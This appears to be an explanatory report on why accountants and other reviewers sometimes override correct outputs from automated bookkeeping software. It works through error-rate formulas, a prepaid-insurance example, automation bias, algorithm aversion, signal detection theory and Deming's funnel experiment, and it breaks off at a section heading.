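# When people override correct automated outputs: accountants and routine processing

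## What does it mean to override a correct automated output?

Accounting software now does much of the routine work that bookkeepers once did by hand. It reads bank records and invoices, works out what each payment was for, matches payments to the bills they settle and records the results in a company's books. An accountant or bookkeeper then checks the work. An override is a person's change to an automated system's output. Businesses keep a person in the process to correct the software's mistakes, but a reviewer can also replace a correct entry with an incorrect one. This is a wrong override, and it wastes the reviewer's time and makes the books less accurate.

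Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026), an announcement from a New Zealand company that sells accounting software to small businesses, reports that one feature had automatically reconciled more than 100 million transactions while still in beta testing. Reconciling means making the books agree with the bank's records. The announcement also introduced a way to change an account code directly on a reconciled line. Before that, users sometimes had to remove the whole reconciliation to change one code. The new option makes it quicker to fix a wrong code, but also to replace a correct code with a wrong one.

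### From bank record to ledger

A ledger is the full record of a business's transactions, sorted into accounts. An account code assigns a transaction to one of those accounts, such as rent, wages or office supplies. Every transaction is recorded in at least two accounts, and its two sides, called debit and credit, must be equal.

In QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting program, a payment that has cleared the bank first appears in a "pending" list, where it does not yet affect the books. The software looks for a matching record already in the books, such as an invoice the business has sent, and if it finds none, it looks for a category. According to Intuit's *Learn about updates to the new AI-powered banking page*, QuickBooks fills in a category in advance only when it has high confidence in the suggestion. It bases the suggestion on the bank's description of the payment, attached documents, the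 user's past choices and sometimes how other businesses have categorised similar payments. The user can look up the reason for the suggestion and keep or change the category before selecting "Post", which adds the transaction to the books and reports. Choosing the category takes a second or two, but it determines which tax forms the amount appears on and whether it counts as income, expense or capital.

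The system bases such suggestions on a confidence score, its estimate of the probability that an output is correct. Intuit groups the transactions with the highest confidence under the heading "Ready to post", and the user can post the whole group with one click. Workday's program, which larger organisations use, lists up to three suggested matches in decreasing order of confidence, and a person may accept one of them, according to the help page *Match Exceptions with AI Bank Reconciliation*. Xero's feature reconciles the high-confidence transactions itself, so a person reviews them after they are entered.

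A score can also be a plain number. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post by a researcher who works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, gives the example of a system that names a vendor with 90% confidence. Such scores are well calibrated if they match the share of outputs that turn out right, so about nine in ten predictions scored at 90% should be correct. The post cautions that a system can be well calibrated across thousands of invoices and still give a misleading score for the one a reviewer has to decide on, because the "comparable" invoices behind the 90% may differ from it in ways that matter.

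### One premium, two entries

Suppose a business pays $12,000 on 1 December for insurance that covers the next twelve months. The business uses accrual accounting, so it records a cost in the period when the cost is used up, regardless of when it pays. An accrual is an entry for income earned or a cost incurred before cash changes hands, such as wages that staff have earned but not yet received. A prepaid expense is a cost paid in advance, which stays on the books as an asset until the business has received the benefit.

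OpenStax's *4.2 Discuss the Adjustment Process and Illustrate Common Types of Adjusting Entries*, a chapter of a free accounting textbook, works through a smaller case, a six-month, $4,500 insurance policy. When the company pays, it debits Prepaid Insurance and credits Cash. At the end of each month, it moves $750 to Insurance Expense. The $12,000 premium in this report's example calls for the same kind of first entry, which the software posts. A reviewer then sees the word "insurance" on the bank line, finds an account called Insurance Expense, and recodes the payment to it.

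| | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The software's entry (correct) | Prepaid Insurance $12,000 | Cash $12,000 |
| The entry after the reviewer's change (incorrect) | Insurance Expense $12,000 | Cash $12,000 |

Both entries balance and take the right amount out of Cash, so the books agree with the bank either way and no arithmetical check will flag the second one. The entries differ only in whether they record the twelve months of insurance cover as something the business still owns or has already used. On 1 December it has used none, so the second entry is wrong, and the mistake also carries into the accounts of the following months.

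The software's entry is correct only because of how this business keeps its books. Boise State University's *Ch. 2 Financial Statements and Adjusting Entries* describes the simpler cash basis, which measures a period's performance by cash received and paid. A business on that basis would record the whole premium as an expense when it paid, and the reviewer's change would be right. Even on the accrual basis, a company large enough to consider $12,000 insignificant might have a policy of expensing such amounts immediately.

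Judging an override therefore requires the ground truth, an answer established independently of both the system and the reviewer. For the premium, the dates on the insurance policy and the company's accounting policy supply it. Day-to-day bookkeeping seldom provides anything so firm, which makes vendors' accuracy figures less reliable. Xero's *The first pass, done. The final say, yours* claims that the feature reconciles over 60% of the transactions it sees, with about 96% accuracy. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of automatically reconciled lines that users did not correct, averaged over April to July 2026. A wrong override therefore lowers the software's measured accuracy, and an error that nobody notices raises it. Users changed about four in every hundred of these lines, but we can't tell from the figure how many of those four were originally right or how many of the other ninety-six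 were wrong.

### Four results of review

Once someone has established the ground truth, they can sort a reviewed output by whether it was correct when it reached the reviewer and whether the reviewer changed it.

| | Reviewer leaves it alone | Reviewer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output was incorrect** | Machine error accepted (a wrong acceptance) | Machine error corrected |
| **Output was correct** | Correct output left alone | Correct output changed (a wrong override) |

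The premium can end up in any of the four cells. If the software had coded it to Insurance Expense, a reviewer who moved it to Prepaid Insurance would have corrected a machine error, and a reviewer who approved it would have made a wrong acceptance. Because the software coded it to Prepaid Insurance, approving it leaves a correct output alone and recoding it is a wrong override. The table does not show the case where a reviewer spots a real error but replaces it with a different wrong code, such as by moving the premium from Insurance Expense to Rent. She was right to be suspicious, but her change does not count as a correction because the entry is still wrong.

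Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a similar list for systems that read invoices and bank statements. He would have businesses log each reviewer's action, the time it took and the reason for it, and then separate machine errors corrected, machine errors accepted, correct outputs "unnecessarily changed", and ambiguous items passed on to someone else. The list omits correct outputs left alone, but these are worth counting too, because the "false-correction rate" that Lonkar recommends elsewhere in the paper needs the total number of correct outputs as its denominator. Ten wrong overrides would be 20% of fifty correct entries but only 0.2% of five thousand. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements of reviewers.

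Some changes replace one acceptable code with another. A marketing team's subscription to a design program, for example, could reasonably go under Software or Marketing. A reviewer who moves it from one to the other neither fixes nor introduces an error, but she spends time and may make this month's books harder to compare with last month's. *Beyond the Hype*, a white paper from the accounting-software company Digits, describes accounting practice as inherently subjective, with significant variation in how individual accountants classify transactions. Digits was comparing its own classification system with general-purpose language models and had a commercial reason to stress this point, but the claim is plausible for codes like these.

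A study that counts wrong overrides but allows only one right code for each transaction will record some harmless preferences as errors, making reviewers look worse than they are. It will also make the software look worse whenever the software chose another defensible code. Lonkar sensibly proposes that when a field in a document remains ambiguous after careful reading, the reference answer should be a set of values or an explicit mark of ambiguity, never a single invented value. The same rule would work for account codes.

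### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of call workers who used an algorithm's risk scores to decide which cases to screen in, looks for two kinds of error associated with this bias. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a bookkeeper misses a duplicate payment that the software did not flag. An error of commission is acting on a mistaken output, as when she approves a wrong code because the software had already filled it in.

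Stanford Graduate School of Business reports on research by Choi and Xie into accountants who work with AI. Junior staff were more likely to accept outputs at face value, even when the system had flagged them as uncertain. Senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative, which in bookkeeping is usually the reviewer's own judgement. It leads people to override correct outputs, whereas automation bias leads them to accept wrong ones. The same person can do both. A bookkeeper might post fifty suggestions with one click in the morning and spend the afternoon recoding entries that were correct. A manager who responds to automation bias by telling staff to trust the software less may well make algorithm aversion worse.

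Both terms describe tendencies, and one bad decision does not establish a tendency. The reviewer who recoded the premium may have no opinion about the software. She may have misread the bank line or never learned how prepayments work. Initial doubt does not always lead to an override either. *Learning from Accountants* mentions several cases in which the AI was right and a sceptical reviewer, after some delay, agreed with it and kept the correct output.

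A reviewer may also be right to disagree with the software because she has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. Suppose the owner has told her that the $12,000 policy covers his own house, not the business. Then Prepaid Insurance was the wrong code from the start, even if it looked sensible given the bank record, and her change corrects a machine error. Any attempt to reduce wrong overrides has to allow changes like this one.

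### Mistaken overrides and management override

In auditing, the word "override" has an older meaning that implies wrongdoing. When Intuit tells accountants that they can "confidently override" a suggestion, it means only that they can change it. Auditors speak of "management override of controls" when managers get around the checks that keep a company's records honest. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of American public companies, warns that managers can often manipulate accounting records directly or indirectly, and that they may do so by overriding controls that otherwise seem to work well. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the Malaysian edition of an international standard, requires auditors to treat management override as a fraud risk whatever they think of the particular company, which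 is one reason they test journal entries.

Both standards separate fraud from error by intent. A wrong override in the review of automated outputs is an honest mistake. The reviewer meant to change the code but not to misstate the accounts, and the international standard's definition of fraud requires deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. A finance director who ordered the same recoding to lower this year's reported profit would intend to misstate them, although the ledger entries would be the same.

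When a business assesses the value of reviewing automated outputs, it has to count the errors that reviewers introduce, including those made in good faith. The value depends on three rates. The machine error rate, *e*, is the share of automated outputs that are incorrect before review. The correction rate, *d*, is the share of those incorrect outputs that review corrects. The wrong-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that review makes incorrect. Good software produces many more correct entries than incorrect ones, so even a small *f* can offset much of the benefit of review. If *f* is high enough, review introduces more errors than it corrects.

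## When does checking add more errors than it removes?

A business can use the rates *e*, *d* and *f* to calculate the share of its entries that will be wrong after review, and how low *f* must be for review to help.

### The error rate after review

Some of the errors left after review are machine errors that the reviewer failed to correct. Their share of all entries is *e*(1 − *d*), the machine error rate multiplied by the share of machine errors that review leaves in place. The rest are wrong overrides. Their share is (1 − *e*)*f*, the share of outputs that were correct to begin with multiplied by the share of those that review makes incorrect. Together they give:

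error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps when this total is smaller than *e*. That is the same as saying that wrong overrides, (1 − *e*)*f*, must be fewer than corrections, *ed*. Dividing both by 1 − *e* gives the condition for review to help:

*f* < *d* · *e*/(1 − *e*)

Suppose software posts 10,000 transactions and gets 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors. The software produces 200 incorrect entries and 9,800 correct ones, and the reviewer corrects 120 of the errors and leaves 80. If she also makes 1% of the correct entries wrong (*f* = 1%), she adds 98 errors, and the books end up with 178, which is 22 fewer than before the review. If *f* is 2%, she adds 196 errors and the total rises to 276. She breaks even when *f* is about 1.22%, because she then adds 120 errors and corrects 120.

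A reviewer with an *f* of 1% leaves 99 out of every 100 correct entries alone, but 98 of her 218 changes, about 45%, are wrong overrides. (The share would be a little lower if she also replaced some of the 80 remaining errors with different wrong codes.) A manager can tell whether review is reducing errors by determining the correct codes for a sample of the entries she changed, since all her corrections and wrong overrides are among them. To work out *d* and *f*, he would also have to sample the entries she left alone.

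Accuracy before and after review doesn't show how often the reviewer corrects wrong answers or how often it spoils correct ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) re-examines a published test in which the language model GPT-4 checked its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. GPT-4 had 191 right before the check and 183 after. It must have spoiled at least eight correct answers, but it could have spoiled as many as 17 if it also corrected all nine of its original mistakes.

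### The same reviewer with better software

If a software improvement lowers *e* from 2% to 0.5%, the break-even *f* falls from 1.22% to 0.30%. The table holds the reviewer's rates constant at *d* = 60% and *f* = 1%.

| Machine error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 490 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
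| 2% | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | about 100 | about 120 |

This reviewer halves the errors of the worst system but more than doubles those of the best. She adds more errors than she removes once the machine error rate drops below 1.64%, even though her own work has not changed. A business that introduced review when its software was poor could therefore pass that point by installing updates.

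Reitich derives the same condition for language models that revise each other's answers, and expresses it as the number of points of correction rate (*d*) needed to offset each point of *f*. That number is 3 when the original answers are 75% accurate, 19 when they are 95% accurate and, by the same formula, 49 when they are 98% accurate. Since *d* cannot exceed 100%, a reviewer of 98%-accurate software adds more errors than she removes whenever her *f* is above about 2%, even if she corrects every machine error. If Xero's claimed figure of about 96% measured true accuracy, a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors would break even at an *f* of 2.5%.

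An experiment on lie detection fits this pattern. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written statements along with the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector. Each person was randomly assigned a detector that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. The researchers measured how well the verdicts separated true statements from lies, before and after people adjusted them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adjustments lowered the better detector's score from 0.90 to 0.76. The poorer detector's score rose from 0.54 to 0.57, which was not a statistically significant change. But most people are hardly better than chance at spotting lies, while a bookkeeper knows far more about her client's ledger, so reviewing accounts won't necessarily reduce accuracy this much.

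The wider evidence also gives little reason to assume that adding a person helps. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in businesses, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In some tasks that was the person, so the finding does not show that the combinations usually did worse than the AI.

### Suspecting an error and changing the entry

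A reviewer has to suspect an entry before she changes it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits both rates into these two steps for a system that checks a language model's claims. In bookkeeping, *d* is the chance that she suspects an incorrect entry multiplied by the chance that she then finds the right code. *f* is the chance that she suspects a correct entry multiplied by the chance that she then replaces it with a wrong one.

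In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) measured these steps with language models in both roles. One model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewing model accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model could revise each rejected answer once.

| | Same model as reviewer | Different model as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
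| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Final number correct | 58 | 64 |

The model that reviewed its own work found more of the errors but also rejected 35% of its correct answers. Its *f* was only about 6%, because the revision step left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. The three it changed all became wrong. In this small pilot, the difference between the two final scores was not statistically significant, but the difference in wrongful rejections was large. An accountant who reviews entries usually makes the change herself, so if she wrongly suspects a correct entry, nothing keeps her error out of the ledger unless she looks up the invoice first.

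A manager who asks for more vigilance may therefore raise both *d* and *f*. In the example with 10,000 transactions, raising *d* from 60% to 80% corrects 40 more errors. If *f* also rises by more than 0.41 percentage points, the extra wrong overrides outnumber the extra corrections.

### Errors of unequal cost

So far every error has counted the same, but a mistake in the $12,000 insurance premium matters more than one in a $12 box of pens. To allow for this, one can multiply the number of corrections by the average cost of the errors corrected, and the number of wrong overrides by the average cost of the errors introduced. Review reduces the total cost of errors if:

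*f* < *d* · *e*/(1 − *e*) × (average cost of a corrected error ÷ average cost of an introduced error)

When *f* is 2%, the reviewer corrects 120 errors and introduces 196. She still saves money if the errors she corrects cost more than 1.63 times as much, on average, as the ones she introduces. That could happen if she catches duplicate supplier payments and her own mistakes are mix-ups between similar office expenses. When *f* is 1%, she reduces the number of errors but loses money if her mistakes cost more than 1.22 times as much, on average, as the ones she fixes.

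Lonkar proposes severity weights of this kind for systems that read financial documents, with the weights fixed before anyone sees the results. He also wants a separate error rate for critical items such as amounts and account identifiers, because many correct minor fields can hide one serious mistake in a weighted average.

Review also costs money. Lonkar derives a rule that checking an item is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than the check costs. With an *f* of 1%, 10,000 checks remove a net 22 errors. At an illustrative 50 cents a check, the business spends $5,000, or about $227 for each net error removed. Lonkar's rule takes the error rate after review as given, but that rate depends on both the software and the reviewer, so a business would have to recalculate the rate whenever the software improves.

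### Routine and unusual entries

A single average can hide very different results for different kinds of work. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 transactions are routine, such as monthly rent, and the other 1,000 are unusual. The software makes 45 errors on the routine ones and 155 on the unusual ones, so its overall error rate is still 2%. The reviewer's rates are still 60% and 1% on both kinds.

| | Routine (9,000) | Unusual (1,000) | All (10,000) |
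|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Corrected | 27 | 93 | 120 |
| Wrong overrides | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Errors after review | 108 | 70 | 178 |

Her checking removed many errors from the unusual entries but added errors to the routine ones, for a net reduction of 22. If she had reviewed only the unusual entries, 115 errors would have remained instead of 178, assuming the software could tell which entries were unusual.

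*d* and *f* probably also differ between kinds of entry. The software makes most of its mistakes on hard entries, but the reviewer may find those entries hard too. Reitich found tentative evidence of this in a test where one language model wrote two answers to each of 1,319 mathematics problems and another chose between them. On problems of one to three sentences, the choice raised accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%. On the longest problems, it lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 51.5%, because the second model seldom corrected a wrong answer and more often abandoned a right one. Reitich calls the result exploratory because he picked sentence count after trying six features of the problems. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that review will help wherever the software makes many mistakes.

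Rates measured on one mix of work may also predict accuracy poorly on another. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points when he changed the mix of easy and hard problems. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the average error to 3.8 points. A firm that measures its reviewers in a quiet month could misjudge them at year-end, when more of the entries are accruals and other adjustments.

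Studies of the value of review sometimes set *f* to zero. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on American food-assistance payments before they go out. In the simulation, a failed check leaves the case unchanged and reviewers dismiss every false alarm, so review never adds an error. This assumption does little harm where AI has flagged a possible mistake. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80 of every 100 flags mark real errors and that reviewers correct 64 of those, so they would remove more errors than they added even if they acted on all 20 false flags. The assumption is riskier for the simulation's ordinary checks, in which staff search parts of a case that may contain no error.

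### A second reviewer

To predict the effect of a second reviewer, one can apply the formula again, starting from the error rate that the first reviewer left. If both have a *d* of 60% and an *f* of 1%, the first cuts 200 errors to 178 and the second cuts 178 to 169. A third would reach 166. However many reviewers follow, the error rate approaches:

*f*/(*d* + *f*)

In this example, the error rate levels off at 1.64%, or 164 errors. If the software starts with 50 errors, the same reviewers raise the count to about 120 after one review and 147 after a second, and further reviews bring it closer to 164.

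Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent limit for language models that repeatedly check their own answers. They tested eight models over five rounds of checking, and accuracy closely followed the predicted curves. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

The prediction assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same at every round, which may not be true of human reviewers. The errors that survive a first review are likely to be the harder ones, which would lower the second reviewer's *d*. She may also misread a vague bank description in the same way the first reviewer did. When Reitich combined the rates of two successive model steps, the result closely matched the observed outcome on average but was off by up to 13 percentage points for some tasks.

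People may also work differently when they know that someone will check them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares officials' calls in tennis with and without a later review that could correct them. With review in place, balls mistakenly called "in" rose from 5.61 to 6.19 per 100 calls, while balls mistakenly called "out" fell from 8.28 to 6.27. These are raw figures, not adjusted for other differences between the matches. If a bookkeeper reacts similarly when she knows that a senior colleague will check her work, her *d* and *f* will change.

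A second person can do more good by checking only the entries that the first reviewer changed. The main example has 218 such entries, including all 98 wrong overrides. If the second person judged 90% of them correctly, she would restore about 88 correct entries and undo 12 good corrections, leaving about 102 errors instead of 178. She would not see the 80 machine errors that the first reviewer missed. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (2018) tested a related idea for finding software security flaws, using simulated human mistakes. Under its method, half of the inspected files were rechecked, and that half contained 96% of the mistakes.

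### Deming's funnel

Some automated outputs are estimates that nobody expects to be exactly right, such as next month's electricity bill. It makes more sense to judge these by how far off they are than to count them as correct or incorrect. A reviewer who adjusts the estimates after every miss can make them less accurate.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, demonstrated this with a funnel and a marble. The experimenter drops the marble through the funnel towards a target on a sheet of paper, and it stops a little way off in a random direction. Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for what to do next. Under rule 1, the experimenter leaves the funnel over the target. Under rule 2, he moves it from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. Rule 1 gives better results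 when the process is stable, even though rule 2 seems sensible. Rules 3 and 4 do worse than both. Rule 3 measures the same correction from the target instead of from the funnel's current position, and rule 4 puts the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. Reshef writes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that rule 2 keeps the system stable but with a larger variance, rule 3 makes it "explode", and rule 4 takes it further and further from the target.

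A little algebra shows how much larger the variance becomes under rule 2. Let *u*(*t*) be the random part of drop *t*. It averages zero, has the same variance every time and does not depend on earlier drops. If the funnel stands at position *s*, measured from the target, the marble lands at *s* + *u*(*t*). The experimenter then moves the funnel back by that whole distance, which puts it at *s* − (*s* + *u*(*t*)), or −*u*(*t*). The next marble therefore lands at:

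*u*(*t* + 1) − *u*(*t*)

Each result now includes the noise from both the latest drop and the one before. The variances of independent quantities add, even when one is subtracted from the other, so the variance is twice what it would be if the funnel were left alone. The typical miss grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

The same thing happens if software estimates the electricity bill at $10,000 a month, the bills vary randomly around that figure, and a reviewer adjusts each estimate by the previous month's error.

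| Month | Actual bill | Software's estimate | Software's miss | Reviewer's estimate | Reviewer's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $10,400 | $10,000 | $400 | $10,000 | $400 |
| February | $9,700 | $10,000 | $300 | $10,400 | $700 |
| March | $10,100 | $10,000 | $100 | $9,700 | $400 |
| April | $10,200 | $10,000 | $200 | $10,100 | $100 |

The reviewer does better in April, when the bill is above average for the second month running, but over time she loses accuracy. Deming called such adjustments tampering, which *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* defines as reacting to random variation as if it had a particular cause. The Deming Institute, which promotes his ideas, gives the example of setting new budgets from the variances in earlier ones. It also describes a classroom experiment with a catapult in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*. Results varied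 most when volunteers adjusted their aim to hit the target, and much less when the team kept the catapult still and launched it the same way each time.

The result holds only for a process that is stable and unbiased. If the electricity price has gone up and every estimate is now too low, the reviewer should raise the estimates. Even adjusting each estimate by the full amount of the last miss can then help. This removes a constant bias but doubles the variance, so it reduces the average squared miss when the bias is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the misses over several months would give her a steadier measure of the bias.

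The funnel calculation does not apply to account codes. Prepaid Insurance is not a certain distance above or below Insurance Expense, so a reviewer who finds one payment under the wrong code has no deviation to subtract from the next payment. Errors in codes also do not cancel out or average to zero. Whether checking codes helps depends on how many entries she corrects and how many she makes wrong, and those numbers depend on *e*, *d* and *f*.

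## Why do competent people change outputs that are right?

When a reviewer wrongly overrides a correct entry, something about the entry first makes her doubt it. She then decides the doubt is strong enough to act on and makes the change. With the $12,000 premium, the word "insurance" on the bank line makes her doubt the entry. She could resolve the doubt by looking up the policy dates, but if she already feels sure, she recodes the payment without checking.

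### How strong a doubt is worth acting on?

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether a faint signal is present. When someone reviews accounts, the signal is an error. Every entry arouses some suspicion, and incorrect entries arouse more on average, but some errors look ordinary and some correct entries look odd. The reviewer has a threshold, perhaps without knowing it, and changes every entry that arouses more suspicion than that, including any correct ones.

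Suppose that suspicion of correct entries follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that suspicion of incorrect entries follows the same curve with a higher mean, *s*. The separation *s* measures how well she can tell the two apart. (Textbooks write it as *d*′, which has nothing to do with the correction rate *d*.) Call her threshold *c*. If she always finds the right code once she decides to change an incorrect entry, her two rates are:

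*d* = 1 − Φ(*c* − *s*)

*f* = 1 − Φ(*c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. When she lowers *c*, more of both curves lies above the threshold, so she corrects more errors but also spoils more correct entries.

The reviewer in the earlier example has a *d* of 60% and an *f* of 1%, which give a separation of about 2.58 and a threshold of about 2.33. The table shows what would happen if she kept the same ability to spot errors but moved her threshold. The software again produces 10,000 entries, 200 of them incorrect.

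| Threshold | *d* | *f* | Corrected | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 72% | 2.3% | 144 | 223 | 279 |
| 2.33 | 60% | 1.0% | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| 2.80 | 41% | 0.26% | 83 | 25 | 142 |
| 3.20 | 27% | 0.07% | 54 | 7 | 153 |

She would leave fewer errors in the books if she ignored more of her doubts, up to a threshold of about 2.8. Beyond that, she would miss more corrections than she would avoid wrong overrides. Better evidence would also help. If reading the invoices raised her separation to 3 and she kept *f* at 1%, her *d* would rise to 75% and 148 errors would remain.

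### When most suspicious entries are correct

The best threshold for changing an entry is high because errors are rare. Before the accountant looks at an entry, the odds are 49 to 1 that it is right. Suppose that 60% of the incorrect entries have an account name that looks odd to her, and only 5% of the correct ones do. In 10,000 entries, an odd-looking name would appear on 120 incorrect entries and 490 correct ones. About four in five of the entries that look odd are therefore right, even though an incorrect entry is 12 times as likely to have an odd-looking name.

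If all errors are equally serious, an accountant should change an entry because of a warning sign only when that sign is more than 49 times as common among incorrect entries as among correct ones. If missing an error is ten times as serious as introducing one, the threshold drops to 4.9. Even when an odd name doesn't justify a change, it may be a good reason to open the invoice.

Psychologists use the term "base-rate neglect" for judging a case by its particulars while ignoring how common such cases are. An accountant can fall into it by keeping old habits. If she learned to review when one entry in ten was wrong, changing every entry with a given warning sign would have reduced errors as long as the sign was more than nine times as common among wrong entries as among right ones. An odd account name could have been such a sign. Of 10,000 entries, 600 wrong ones and 450 right ones would have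 had an odd name, so changing them all would have fixed more errors than it introduced. With better software, most entries with odd names are right, and the same habit adds errors.

An accountant may not notice from her daily work that anything has changed. She sees the machine errors she catches, but she doesn't see her wrong overrides unless someone checks what the correct output was. She may count those overrides as catches too.

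### Losing confidence after a visible error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how seeing an algorithm make mistakes affects people's trust in it. In the first of five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each of a set of real former students, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well the student had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

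The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. Another made its own forecasts for 15 students and then saw the true results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned $1.

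Participants would have earned more by choosing the model, $1.78 against $1.38, because its bonus forecasts missed by an average of 22.1 percentiles and their own missed by 26.6. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Those who had seen only the model's results also rated their confidence in it lower, at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

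Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts (about 82%) saw the model outperform the human forecaster. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts. One of the three used a different task, ranking American states by number of air passengers, and the model's average error on it was about half the participants'.

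These participants made one choice for all their bonus forecasts, whereas a bookkeeper decides entry by entry. The studies therefore give no estimate of *f*, but they suggest a source of some needless doubts. A bookkeeper who finds a loan repayment under Sales may begin to distrust the entries around it, even though she should expect an occasional mistake from software that gets 2% of entries wrong.

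### Preferring one's own answer

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs and let them use an automated aid's answers. The students tended to rely on themselves even when the aid had been more accurate. The researchers suggested that people expect automation to be perfect, which makes its mistakes stand out.

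Some smaller results from Dietvorst and colleagues help explain this preference. Most participants who had equal confidence in the model and the human still chose the human forecasts, so the model had to seem clearly better before people would use it. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. The researchers suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger in people whom an algorithm threatens to replace, though they are cautious because the comparison runs across two experiments. This could apply to accountants, many of whom now check software that does work they used to do.

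Easy work may make the problem worse. In one of the studies, some participants earned their bonus for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, rather than five. They were more confident in their own forecasts than the other participants were, at 3.20 against 2.67 on the five-point scale. But they were hardly more confident in the model, and they chose it less often. If bookkeepers react the same way, they will be most confident in their own judgment on routine entries, where an override is more likely to be wrong.

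Expertise doesn't necessarily stop people from changing correct outputs. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on an algorithm and performed worse as a result. A reviewer who knows more has more grounds for disagreeing with the software, and she may not notice that some of them are poor.

In contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This can be reconciled with the earlier results. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people had more confidence in the model before they saw it make mistakes, and people who compare two outside advisers don't have to give up their own opinion in favour of a machine's. A reviewer of accounts, by contrast, sees the software's mistakes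 every week and usually has her own opinion.

### Giving one's own information too much weight

A reviewer who disagrees with the software should ask whether she has relevant information that the software lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend instead to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this naive advice weighting, and they found it in an online experiment in which people predicted product demand with an algorithm's help.

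A reviewer who always gives her own guess the same weight can change the software's estimate too much when she has no extra information and too little when she does. Suppose the software predicts $10,000 for the electricity bill, she guesses $12,000, and she gives her guess a weight of 40%. She enters $10,800. In an ordinary month, when her guess is only a feeling, the bill comes to $10,000 and her change has introduced an $800 error. In another month, she guesses $12,000 because she knows that the factory has added a night shift. She enters $10,800 again, but the bill comes to $12,000, so she is $1,200 short.

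A reviewer can't average two account codes as she could two numerical estimates, but she might do something similar by going with her own reading in four out of ten disagreements, whether or not she has seen the invoice. She would then override correct codes when she had no extra information and accept some wrong ones when she did.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report a related mistake among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and treated the two as statistically independent. In bookkeeping, the software and the reviewer often read the same few words on a bank line. Misleading words can mislead both, so the reviewer's reading is less useful as a second opinion than it feels.

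Ignoring a score can be reasonable when the reviewer has much more information. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, showed college admissions officers a score for each of 19,545 applications, chosen at random from those of two similarly accurate models. A more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, which the models didn't use. Since admissions decisions have no single correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the officers were right to give the scores little weight.

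### The broken leg

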